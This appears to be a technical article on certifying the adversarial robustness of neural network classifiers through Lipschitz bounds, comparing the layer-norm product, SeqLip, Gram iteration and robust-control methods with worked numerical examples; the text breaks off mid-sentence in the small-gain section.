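# Certifying the robustness of layered neural networks with norm bounds and structured uncertainty

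## What has to be certified

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers reported in 2013 and 2014 that, for many trained classifiers, an input change too small for a person to notice can alter the predicted class. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Testing cannot rule out such inputs because it covers only the changes that were tried. A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size alters the predicted class.

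*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the trade-offs of several ways to certify robustness. Complete verification encodes the network and the allowed input changes as a system of constraints for a solver. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the method is too slow for large ones. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Lipschitz methods need a single upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Once that bound is known, certifying an input takes one ordinary run of the network.

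It is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful. The quickest method multiplies the layers' maximum amplification factors, which gives a valid bound that is often far too large. Methods from robust control, the branch of engineering that guarantees the behaviour of feedback systems with imperfectly known parts, give smaller bounds by accounting for how the layers fit together, but they need more computation.

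### The network and its sensitivity

A *feedforward network* passes its input $x$ through the layers in order. In the notation of Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, set $x^0 = x$ and compute

$$x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k) \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, \ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell.$$

Each $W^k$ is a matrix of weights and each $b^k$ is a vector of constants, called *biases*. The function $\phi$ applies one fixed scalar function, the *activation*, to each entry of its input, and each of these entries is called a *neuron*. The standard example is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With one ReLU neuron, input weight 3, bias −1 and output weight 2, the network is $f(x) = 2\max(0, 3x - 1)$, so $f(1) = 4$.

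A *perturbation* is a vector $\delta$ added to the input, and its size here is its Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$. In a 28 × 28 pixel image, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.28, the same as shifting one pixel by 0.28.

The *Lipschitz constant* of $f$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, or equivalently the smallest $L$ such that $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The one-neuron network above has Lipschitz constant 6, because moving the input from 1 to 1.5 moves the output from 4 to 7, and no pair of inputs gives a higher ratio.

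For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the *spectral norm*, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and sends $(0, 1)$ to zero, so its spectral norm is 5. Subtracting two outputs of a layer cancels the biases, so the Lipschitz constant of the layer's linear part is the spectral norm of its weights. For a whole network, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) reaches at any input.

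An activation satisfies a *slope restriction* on $[\alpha, \beta]$ if every straight line between two points on its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For example, ReLU rises from 0 to 3 between inputs −1 and 3, so the line between those points has slope 0.75. All such lines for ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also use the interval $[0, 1]$ for tanh and sigmoid, though it is wider than necessary for sigmoid. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the steepest slope of a sigmoid is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work.

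The upper end of the interval limits how much a neuron can amplify its input. When the lower end is 0, the activation never decreases as its input grows. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the product of the layers' norms does not use this second property.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Suppose the network gives input $x$ its highest score for class $y$. The *margin* $m$ is the gap between that score and the second-highest, so scores of 8, 3 and 1 give a margin of 5. The predicted class can change only if the difference in scores, $f_y - f_j$, falls to zero or below for some other class $j$.

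That gap is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Such a vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the score vector moves, which is itself at most $L\|\delta\|$:

$$\big|(f_y - f_j)(x + \delta) - (f_y - f_j)(x)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

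Every gap starts at $m$ or more, so every gap stays positive while $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| < m$. The *certified radius* is

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the worst-case change in the scores. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, the winning score can fall by 0.707 while the rival score rises by 0.707, which shrinks the gap by 1.414. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the certificate applies to the scores before the softmax.

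Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version. Let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that matrix. The gap then changes by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$. When the bounds are built layer by layer, this version is never worse than the first, and it can be much better when two classes have similar rows. For example, if the last layer has only the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, their difference has length 0.632 and $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm is 1.897, so the certified radius triples.

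A large margin gives only a small certified radius if the $L$ dividing it is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph for two classifiers. For an ordinary ResNet-56, a standard deep image classifier, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have Lipschitz constant at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

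### Why the bound must err upwards

The radius has $L$ in its denominator, so overestimating $L$ makes the radius smaller than it could be, but the guarantee still holds. Underestimating $L$ makes the radius too large, and the guarantee may be false.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that an existing certifier can wrongly certify images as robust. They took a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. These changes offset each other, so the network stayed about as sensitive as before, but a bug in the certifier made it compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. The certifier then counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. The researchers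 found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Besides bugs, sampling can also cause underestimates. The robustness score CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points near an input and extrapolates to the steepest one. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a staircase function, placed in front of any fragile network, rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the network looks perfectly robust, although it is as fragile as before. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function properly Lipschitz, but the samples still miss the ramps. As Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, the usual routine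 for computing spectral norms, also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early is unsafe because it underestimates the norm.

### What a tighter bound buys

Any valid upper bound gives a true certificate, and a smaller bound gives a larger radius for the same network and input. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports three valid bounds for one small ReLU network trained on MNIST, computed with increasingly sophisticated methods. For each bound, the table lists the radius for an input with an illustrative margin of 5 and the margin an input needs for a radius of 0.2.

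| Lipschitz bound | Radius at margin 5 | Margin needed for radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.78 | 0.132 | 7.57 |
| 21.94 | 0.161 | 6.21 |
| 17.88 | 0.198 | 5.06 |

For the same network, the best bound certifies a radius 50% larger than the worst does. The last column matters more in practice, because people usually fix a radius and count how many inputs they can certify. At radius 0.2, the third bound certifies an image with margin 6, but the first two do not.

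A tighter bound can enlarge a certificate by much more than 50%. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to find what makes certificates too small, using a small image classifier trained without special regularisation. Their layer-by-layer bound was an estimated 39.9 times the network's true Lipschitz constant. Replacing the true constant with a local one, valid only near the given input, would have enlarged the certificate by a further factor of just 1.13. The smallest perturbation that an attack could find was 1.82 times the size of that local certificate. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, so 39.9 may overstate the looseness, but the layer-by-layer bound was clearly what most needed improving on this network.

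A larger certified radius does not make a prediction more likely to be correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as a 9. A classifier that returns "7" for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius, but it is useless. Researchers therefore report *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the chosen radius. If 950 of 1,000 images are classified correctly, 700 have a certificate and 690 meet both conditions, the certified robust accuracy is 69%. Calculating it requires labelled test data. For a new input without a label, a certificate can establish only that the prediction is stable.

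### The exact constant is out of reach

The tightest global bound is the Lipschitz constant itself. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns the ReLUs can take. The network is linear for any fixed pattern, but 200 neurons allow up to $2^{200}$ patterns, roughly $10^{60}$. Kuang and colleagues list several exact algorithms based on integer programming and branch-and-bound search, but all of them take exponential time in the worst case.

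Later work has ruled out most of the obvious ways around this. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even for networks with few inputs, the running time must include the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability is. Under that assumption, brute-force enumeration of the linear pieces is essentially optimal.

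Approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, even for networks with only two hidden layers. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out efficient approximation even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs, if changes are measured by the sum or maximum of their entries' absolute values instead of by Euclidean length.

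Restricting the network to convex functions makes certification tractable for some norms but not others. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for such networks under the sum-of-entries norm. Under the Euclidean norm, however, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that the exact problem stays intractable as the number of inputs grows, even for the simplest convex networks without biases.

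Most methods therefore aim at a different quantity. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the network at any input is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices in between, and the diagonal entries are the slopes of the activations at that input. The *formal global Lipschitz constant* is the largest norm this product can have when one may choose every slope freely and independently:

$$L_{\text{formal}} = \max_{D_1, \dots, D_\ell} \big\| W^\ell D_\ell W^{\ell-1} D_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1 W^0 \big\|,$$

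where each $D_k$ is diagonal with entries in the allowed range, $[0, 1]$ for ReLU. The name comes from Wang, Prakriya and Jha, in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, who note that most work on global bounds studies this value, whether or not it has a name there.

The formal constant is never below the true one, because the maximum includes every combination of slopes that occurs at a real input. It can be higher, because the maximum also includes many combinations that occur at no input. For example, $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two neurons are never active at the same input, but the formal constant allows both slopes to be 1 at once, which gives 2. The formula also omits the biases, which help determine which combinations occur.

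The formal constant is itself NP-hard to compute in the Euclidean norm, so practical methods bound it from above. A computed bound can be too large because the method overestimates the formal constant, because the formal constant exceeds the true constant, or both. Better optimisation of a slope-based bound can remove only the first error.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to tell the methods apart. Its input weights are $(2, 1)$, its output weights are $(1, -1)$, and its biases are zero unless stated otherwise:

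$$f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x).$$

An input of 3 gives neuron values of 6 and 3 and an output of 3. The network has only one output, so there is no second score to compare it with. If the sign of $f(x)$ decides the class, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/L$, without the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

Kuang and colleagues use the general form of this function, $\sigma(\mu x) - \sigma(\lambda x)$ with $\mu > \lambda > 0$, to show what the slope restriction contributes. Raising the input never lowers either neuron's output, and the network subtracts one output from the other, so their effects partly cancel. The properties of the activations used in a bound determine how much of this cancellation it can account for.

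## Multiplying the norms of the layers

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives the *layer-norm product*, which is unrelated to the network component called layer normalisation. Scaman and Virmaux trace the product to the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Kuang and colleagues call it the "trivial bound", and Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it the "worst bound". It takes little compute, though, and never underestimates the network's Lipschitz constant as long as each layer's norm is correct.

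### Why the product is a valid bound

If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x - y\|,$$

so applying one function after another multiplies their constants at worst.

A single layer computes $\phi(Wx + b)$, and its linear part has Lipschitz constant $\|W\|$. The activation then acts on each entry separately. Its slopes lie between 0 and 1, so it never moves two numbers further apart and cannot lengthen the difference between two vectors. The layer's constant is therefore at most $\|W\|$. Using the composition rule once per layer gives

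$$L \le \|W^\ell\|\,\|W^{\ell-1}\| \cdots \|W^0\|.$$

In the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$, the input weights $(2, 1)$ have norm $\sqrt5$ and the output weights $(1, -1)$ have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because $f(x)$ equals $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. At input 3, the product certifies a radius of 0.95, but the output stays positive until the input has moved by 3.

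The formal constant is the largest value of $|2d_1 - d_2|$ for slopes $d_1$ and $d_2$ between 0 and 1, which is 2. This is twice the true constant, and the product of the norms is 1.58 times the formal constant.

### Computing a norm without underestimating it

Power iteration starts from a random vector $v$, replaces it with $W^\top W v$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, so $\|Wv\|$ approaches the spectral norm. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose norm is 3, $\|Wv\|$ is 2.550 for a starting vector of length 1 with equal entries, 2.859 after one round, and 2.969 after two.

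Stopping the iteration early leaves the estimated norm too low, because $\|Wv\|$ is the stretch in only one direction. These shortfalls compound across layers, so if every norm in a 50-layer network is 1% too low, the product is about 40% too low. Tobler and colleagues add that an iteration starting at right angles to the most stretched direction may never reach it.

*Gram iteration* approaches the norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) describes it as repeated squaring of the matrix itself:

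$$G_0 = W, \qquad G_{i+1} = G_i^\top G_i, \qquad \|W\| \le \|G_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step squares the spectral norm. The final root undoes this squaring and shrinks the Frobenius norm's excess over the spectral norm. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, the successive bounds are 3.606, 3.138, 3.014 and 3.0003.

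*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that every step gives an upper bound and that convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. The program has to rescale the entries because they soon grow too large for a computer to store, and it must undo the rescaling at the end for the result to remain an upper bound.

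Tobler and colleagues also round the entries at each step and add a bound on the rounding error to the result. They tested their certifier on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, whose training had kept the product of its layer norms small. The certifier verified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% verified by an existing program based on power iteration. But the safe method can be slow. Computing the bounds took hours for their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

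*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) observes that a network run in floating-point arithmetic is not exactly a Lipschitz function, because of rounding. Its certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for how far rounding can shift the outputs.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the *kernel*, across an image. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but the norm of the kernel is not the norm of that matrix. For example, the kernel $(1, 1)$ adds neighbouring entries of a signal. If the signal wraps around at the ends, the layer doubles any constant signal, so the norm of the matrix is at least 2, while the Euclidean norm of the kernel is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.

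The full matrix is usually too big to store. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 values per pixel (*channels*), it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building it by using the fact that the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x) - f(0)\|^2$ is $W^\top W x$, which lets standard deep learning software carry out each step of power iteration. The resulting estimate still approaches the norm from below.

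If the kernel wraps around the image edges (*circular padding*), a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency, as Brau and colleagues explain. The layer's norm is exactly the largest of these matrices' norms. In the example, there are 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. Gram iteration gives a safe upper bound on each matrix's norm.

Many networks pad the image with zeros rather than circularly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied methods designed for circular padding to random kernels with other paddings, and found errors that grew sharply with the number of channels. The circular formula can underestimate the norm, which is unsafe for certification. For the kernel $(1, -1)$ on a signal of length 3, it gives 1.732, but the norm with zero padding is 1.802.

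One safe remedy is to apply the circular formula to a larger image. For a kernel of width $k$, adding $k-1$ pixels to each dimension stops anything from wrapping back onto the original image. Deleting some rows and columns of the larger matrix then gives the zero-padded matrix, and deletion cannot raise a norm. In the example, the circular formula at length 4 gives 2, which is above 1.802. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the same deletion argument for some convolutions but relies on a large-image approximation for zero padding, which is not enough for a certificate.

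Another bound takes less computation and does not depend on the image size. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes an earlier method that rearranges the kernel into a matrix in four ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{hw}$ for an $h \times w$ kernel. For the kernel $(1, 1)$ this gives $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 2$, which is exact. The paper also derives a tighter bound of the same kind.

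### When the product is exact

Each matrix stretches one input direction $v$ the most and maps it to an output direction $u$. These are the matrix's leading right and left singular vectors. Two layers together stretch a change by the product of their norms only if the change leaves the first matrix along its $u$, passes through the activation, and enters the second matrix along its $v$.

The activation multiplies each entry of a change by a slope between 0 and 1, so it cannot alter the change's direction without shortening it. The change keeps its full length only if every nonzero entry is multiplied by 1. When each matrix has a single most-stretched direction, the layers can therefore reach the product of their norms only if the $u$ of the first matrix and the $v$ of the second agree, up to sign, and some input gives slope 1 to all the neurons involved.

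Take a first layer that stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, followed by ReLU and one of two possible second layers:

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1_{\text{aligned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1_{\text{orthogonal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer-norm product is $3 \times 2 = 6$ in both cases. With the aligned matrix, a positive change in the first coordinate does grow sixfold. With the orthogonal matrix, the two coordinates grow by factors of 1.5 and 2, so the true constant is 2 and the product is three times too large.

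The product of the layers' norms can be a loose bound even when their singular vectors align. Kuang and colleagues give the example $y = \max(0, 1000x)$ followed by $z = \max(0, -1000y)$. Each layer's input and output is a single number, so there is only one direction and the singular vectors align perfectly. The product of the norms is a million, but $z$ is always zero because $y$ is never negative.

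Misalignment also does not loosen the bound if a matrix stretches every direction equally. For linear networks whose layers multiply to the identity, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product of the norms is exact if and only if every matrix does this. For example, diagonal matrices with entries $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ multiply to the identity, which has norm 1, but their norms multiply to 4.

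### Correcting for misalignment with SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's *SeqLip* replaces the product of norms with a calculation at each activation that takes alignment into account. It starts from the singular value decomposition $W^k = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$, where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the singular vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values. Each inner $\Sigma_k$ lies between two activations, so SeqLip gives its square root to each side:

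$$L_{\text{formal}} \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{\ell} \; \max_{D_k} \big\| \tilde\Sigma_k V_k^\top D_k U_{k-1} \tilde\Sigma_{k-1} \big\|,$$

with $\tilde\Sigma_k = \Sigma_k^{1/2}$ for the inner layers and $\tilde\Sigma_k = \Sigma_k$ for the first and last. The original paper has a slip in its indices, maximising over one layer's slopes but printing the next layer's inside the norm. Pintore and Després give the version with matching indices.

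SeqLip never exceeds the layer-norm product. With one hidden layer there is nothing to split, so SeqLip equals the formal constant. On the two-neuron network, SeqLip gives 2, compared with 3.162 for the layer-norm product.

Scaman and Virmaux also prove a formula that shows where the improvement comes from. Let $r_k$ be the ratio of the second singular value of $W^k$ to its first, and let $a_k$ be the best alignment that the slopes allow, $a_k = \max_{D_k} |\langle D_k v_k, u_{k-1} \rangle|$. Then SeqLip is at most the layer-norm product times

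$$\prod_{k=1}^{\ell} \sqrt{(1 - r_{k-1} - r_k)\,a_k^2 + r_{k-1} + r_k + r_{k-1} r_k}.$$

When one singular value dominates each matrix, the ratios are near zero and each activation contributes a factor of about $a_k$. In the two-neuron network the ratios are exactly zero and $a_1 = 0.632$, which reduces the bound from 3.162 to 2. For independent random directions in a wide layer, $a_k$ tends to $1/\pi$, because the best slopes keep only the coordinates whose contributions share a sign. A network with five weight matrices has four activations between them, so SeqLip could then be smaller than the product of the norms by a factor of $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

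Trained networks are seldom like that. Luo and colleagues point out that the singular vectors of real layers are not independent, and the second singular value is often not small. If both ratios at an activation exceed about 0.414, the formula gives a factor above 1 no matter how poor the alignment is, so it does not guarantee an improvement there.

SeqLip is also hard to compute exactly. The maximum always occurs with every slope at 0 or 1, but a layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ such patterns. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each requires about 3 million norm calculations, which is feasible and far fewer than the $10^{18}$ needed for the formal constant. Exact computation is infeasible even for a single layer of 100 neurons.

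For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which may miss the maximum and underestimate SeqLip, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound. In their ten-layer test, the greedy value was 2,463.36, slightly below the exact value of 2,463.44. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, use similar alignment terms but add a remainder for the singular values they drop. This corrects for the dropped values, but a guaranteed bound still requires the search over slopes to find the true maximum.

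### One linear map or two

Kuang and colleagues prove that the product is tight for short slices of a network. If a slice has one linear map and one activation, in either order, some input puts every neuron at its steepest slope, where the slice amplifies changes by the full norm of the matrix. The theorem covers almost all square matrices when the linear map comes first, and all of them when the activation comes first.

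A second linear map on the other side of the activation removes the guarantee. Suppose 100 neurons all compute $\max(0, x + 1)$ and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product is 100, but the neurons cancel and the output is always zero. With more neurons, the product grows without limit while the true Lipschitz constant stays at zero.

Misaligned singular vectors explain only part of this gap. The formal constant is 50 because its definition allows a slope of 1 for the neurons with positive output weights and 0 for the others. Some other choice of biases would raise the true constant to 50, so no method that ignores biases can give a valid upper bound below 50.

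### How the error grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks of several depths on a task with two inputs. With so few inputs, a fine grid search gives a good estimate of the true constant, though strictly it is a lower bound. The last column gives the average overestimate per activation, found by taking a root of the total ratio.

| Weight layers | Layer-norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search | Average per activation |
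|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 18.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 2.2 |

The overestimate per activation stays near a factor of 2 at every depth, and these factors multiply as layers are added. SeqLip slows the growth, but at ten layers it is still 144 times the grid-search value.

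The product of the layers' norms overestimates at a similar rate in random networks. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) models a ReLU network at initialisation as a product of random matrices with randomly chosen neurons switched off. For wide layers of $n$ neurons with half switched off, its formula implies that the largest singular value of this matrix product grows by a factor of about $\sigma\sqrt{n/2}$ per layer, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights. By a standard result on random matrices, the norm of each matrix is about $2\sigma\sqrt n$. The product of the norms is therefore too large by a factor of about 2.8 per layer at a typical input, or more than 30,000 over ten layers.

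Training can change the rate. Haas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent aligns the singular vectors of neighbouring layers in deep linear networks. Penalising the product of the layer norms during training can reduce the bound's looseness much further.

Without such measures, the product is often useless for deep networks. Kuang and colleagues collect reports of it being loose by factors ranging from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of $3.62 \times 10^7$. With that bound, an input with a margin of 5 would have a certified radius of about $10^{-7}$.

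### A cheap value for comparison

The norm of the product of the weight matrices, $\|W^\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots W^0\|$, is the candidate in the definition of the formal constant with every slope equal to 1. For ReLU, tanh and any other activation whose allowed slopes run from 0 to 1, the formal constant therefore lies between this value and the product of the layers' norms.

Comparing the product of the layer norms with the norm of the multiplied matrices helps show whether a better method could be worth the extra computation. If the product is 20 and the norm of the multiplied matrices is 18, no bound based only on slope restrictions can be more than 10% lower than the product. A wide gap doesn't settle how much a better method could improve the bound. In the two-neuron network, for example, the norm of the multiplied matrices is 1 and the product of the norms is 3.162, while the formal constant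 is 2.

The norm of the product of the weight matrices is a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant if some input gives every neuron a slope of 1 at once. Linear activations always satisfy this condition. So does tanh in a network without biases, because a zero input to the network gives every neuron an input of zero, where tanh has slope 1.

This guarantee does not hold for ReLU. For the earlier example $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, the multiplied weights give 2, twice the true constant. With a single hidden ReLU layer, half the norm of the multiplied weights is always a lower bound on the true constant. Far from the origin in opposite directions, complementary sets of neurons are active, so the two Jacobians add up to $W^1 W^0$ and at least one has half its norm or more. This bound can fail for deeper ReLU networks, as in the example where the weights multiply to minus one million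 and the output is always zero.

The same value can also tighten the upper bound. Pintore and Després give a simplified proof of a result by Combettes and Pesquet that writes each slope matrix as $D = \tfrac12(I + Z)$, where $Z$ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer this gives

$$\|W^1 D W^0\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\|W^1 W^0\| + \tfrac12\,\|W^1\|\,\|W^0\|.$$

For the two-neuron network, the bound is $\tfrac12(1 + 3.162) = 2.081$, close to the formal constant of 2. The bound never exceeds the layer-norm product and, unlike greedy SeqLip, is guaranteed to be an upper bound. Each further hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so ten hidden layers need 1,024. The proof uses only the fact that $Z$ has norm at most 1. It does not use the fact that each neuron acts only on its own signal.

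## Treating activations as block-diagonal uncertainty

Robust control theory covers systems with several unknown parts, each acting only on its own signals, just as each activation acts only on its own neuron's signal. The central quantity is the *structured singular value*, μ. *Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value versus Diagonal Scaling* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2014) credits Doyle and Safonov with independently introducing it to check whether a feedback system tolerates several separate errors in its model.

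To apply the theory to a network, we treat every activation as an unknown component and use only the fact that its *gain*, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change, is at most 1.

### Pulling the activations out of the network

Take any two inputs and follow the difference between them through the network. Let $d$ be the difference between the inputs and $e$ the difference between the outputs. In hidden layer $k$, let $z^k$ and $w^k$ be the differences just before and just after the activations. The biases cancel, which leaves

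$$z^1 = W^0 d, \qquad z^{k+1} = W^k w^k, \qquad e = W^\ell w^\ell.$$

At neuron $i$, the activation turns $z_i$ into $w_i = \delta_i z_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the slope of the line between the two points on its graph. This slope depends on the pair of inputs, but it always satisfies $|\delta_i| \le 1$. We can therefore treat the nonlinear network as a linear one with unknown coefficients.

The next step is to collect everything known in one matrix and everything unknown in another. Stack the hidden layers' differences into two long vectors $z$ and $w$, and write

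$$\begin{pmatrix} e \\ z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} M_{11} & M_{12} \\ M_{21} & M_{22} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d \\ w \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Delta z.$$

The matrix $M$ holds the weights, and $\Delta$ is diagonal with the slopes as its entries. For the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} e \\ z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d \\ w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

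The first row holds the output weights and the first column holds the input weights. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a similar separation but keeps the biases as a constant vector added to the linear part.

Eliminating $z$ and $w$ gives the output change directly:

$$e = \big( M_{11} + M_{12}\,\Delta\,(I - M_{22}\Delta)^{-1} M_{21} \big)\, d.$$

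This expression is a *linear fractional transformation* of $\Delta$, a matrix version of a fraction such as $a + bx/(1 - cx)$. In their tutorial *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, Packard and Doyle (1993) call the equations *well posed* if the inverse exists, because each $d$ then determines the other signals uniquely.

In a feedforward network the inverse always exists. $M_{22}$ carries signals only from one hidden layer to the next, so a signal runs out of layers after at most $\ell$ steps. The inverse is therefore the finite sum $I + M_{22}\Delta + (M_{22}\Delta)^2 + \dots$, and only its last nonzero term connects the first layer to the last. What remains is

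$$e = W^\ell \Delta_\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots \Delta_1 W^0 d,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the part of $\Delta$ that belongs to layer $k$. This is the product in the definition of the formal constant, except that the slopes may now take any value between −1 and 1.

### The small-gain test

Control theorists usually ask whether a loop is stable. A known matrix $M$ and an unknown matrix $\Delta$ form a loop when $u = Mv$ and $v = \Delta u$. These equations always have the solution $u = v = 0$, and Packard and Doyle call the loop stable if there is no other. If there is another, $I - M\Delta$ is singular and the loop has solutions of any size.

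One trip around the loop multiplies the length of $u$ by at most $\|M\|\,\|\Delta\|$. If this product is below 1, a nonzero $u$ would have to be shorter than itself, so $u$ must be zero. The loop is therefore stable for every $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\| < 1/\|M\|$, a condition called the *small-gain test*.

Consider two signals that feed each other with gains of 8 and 2:

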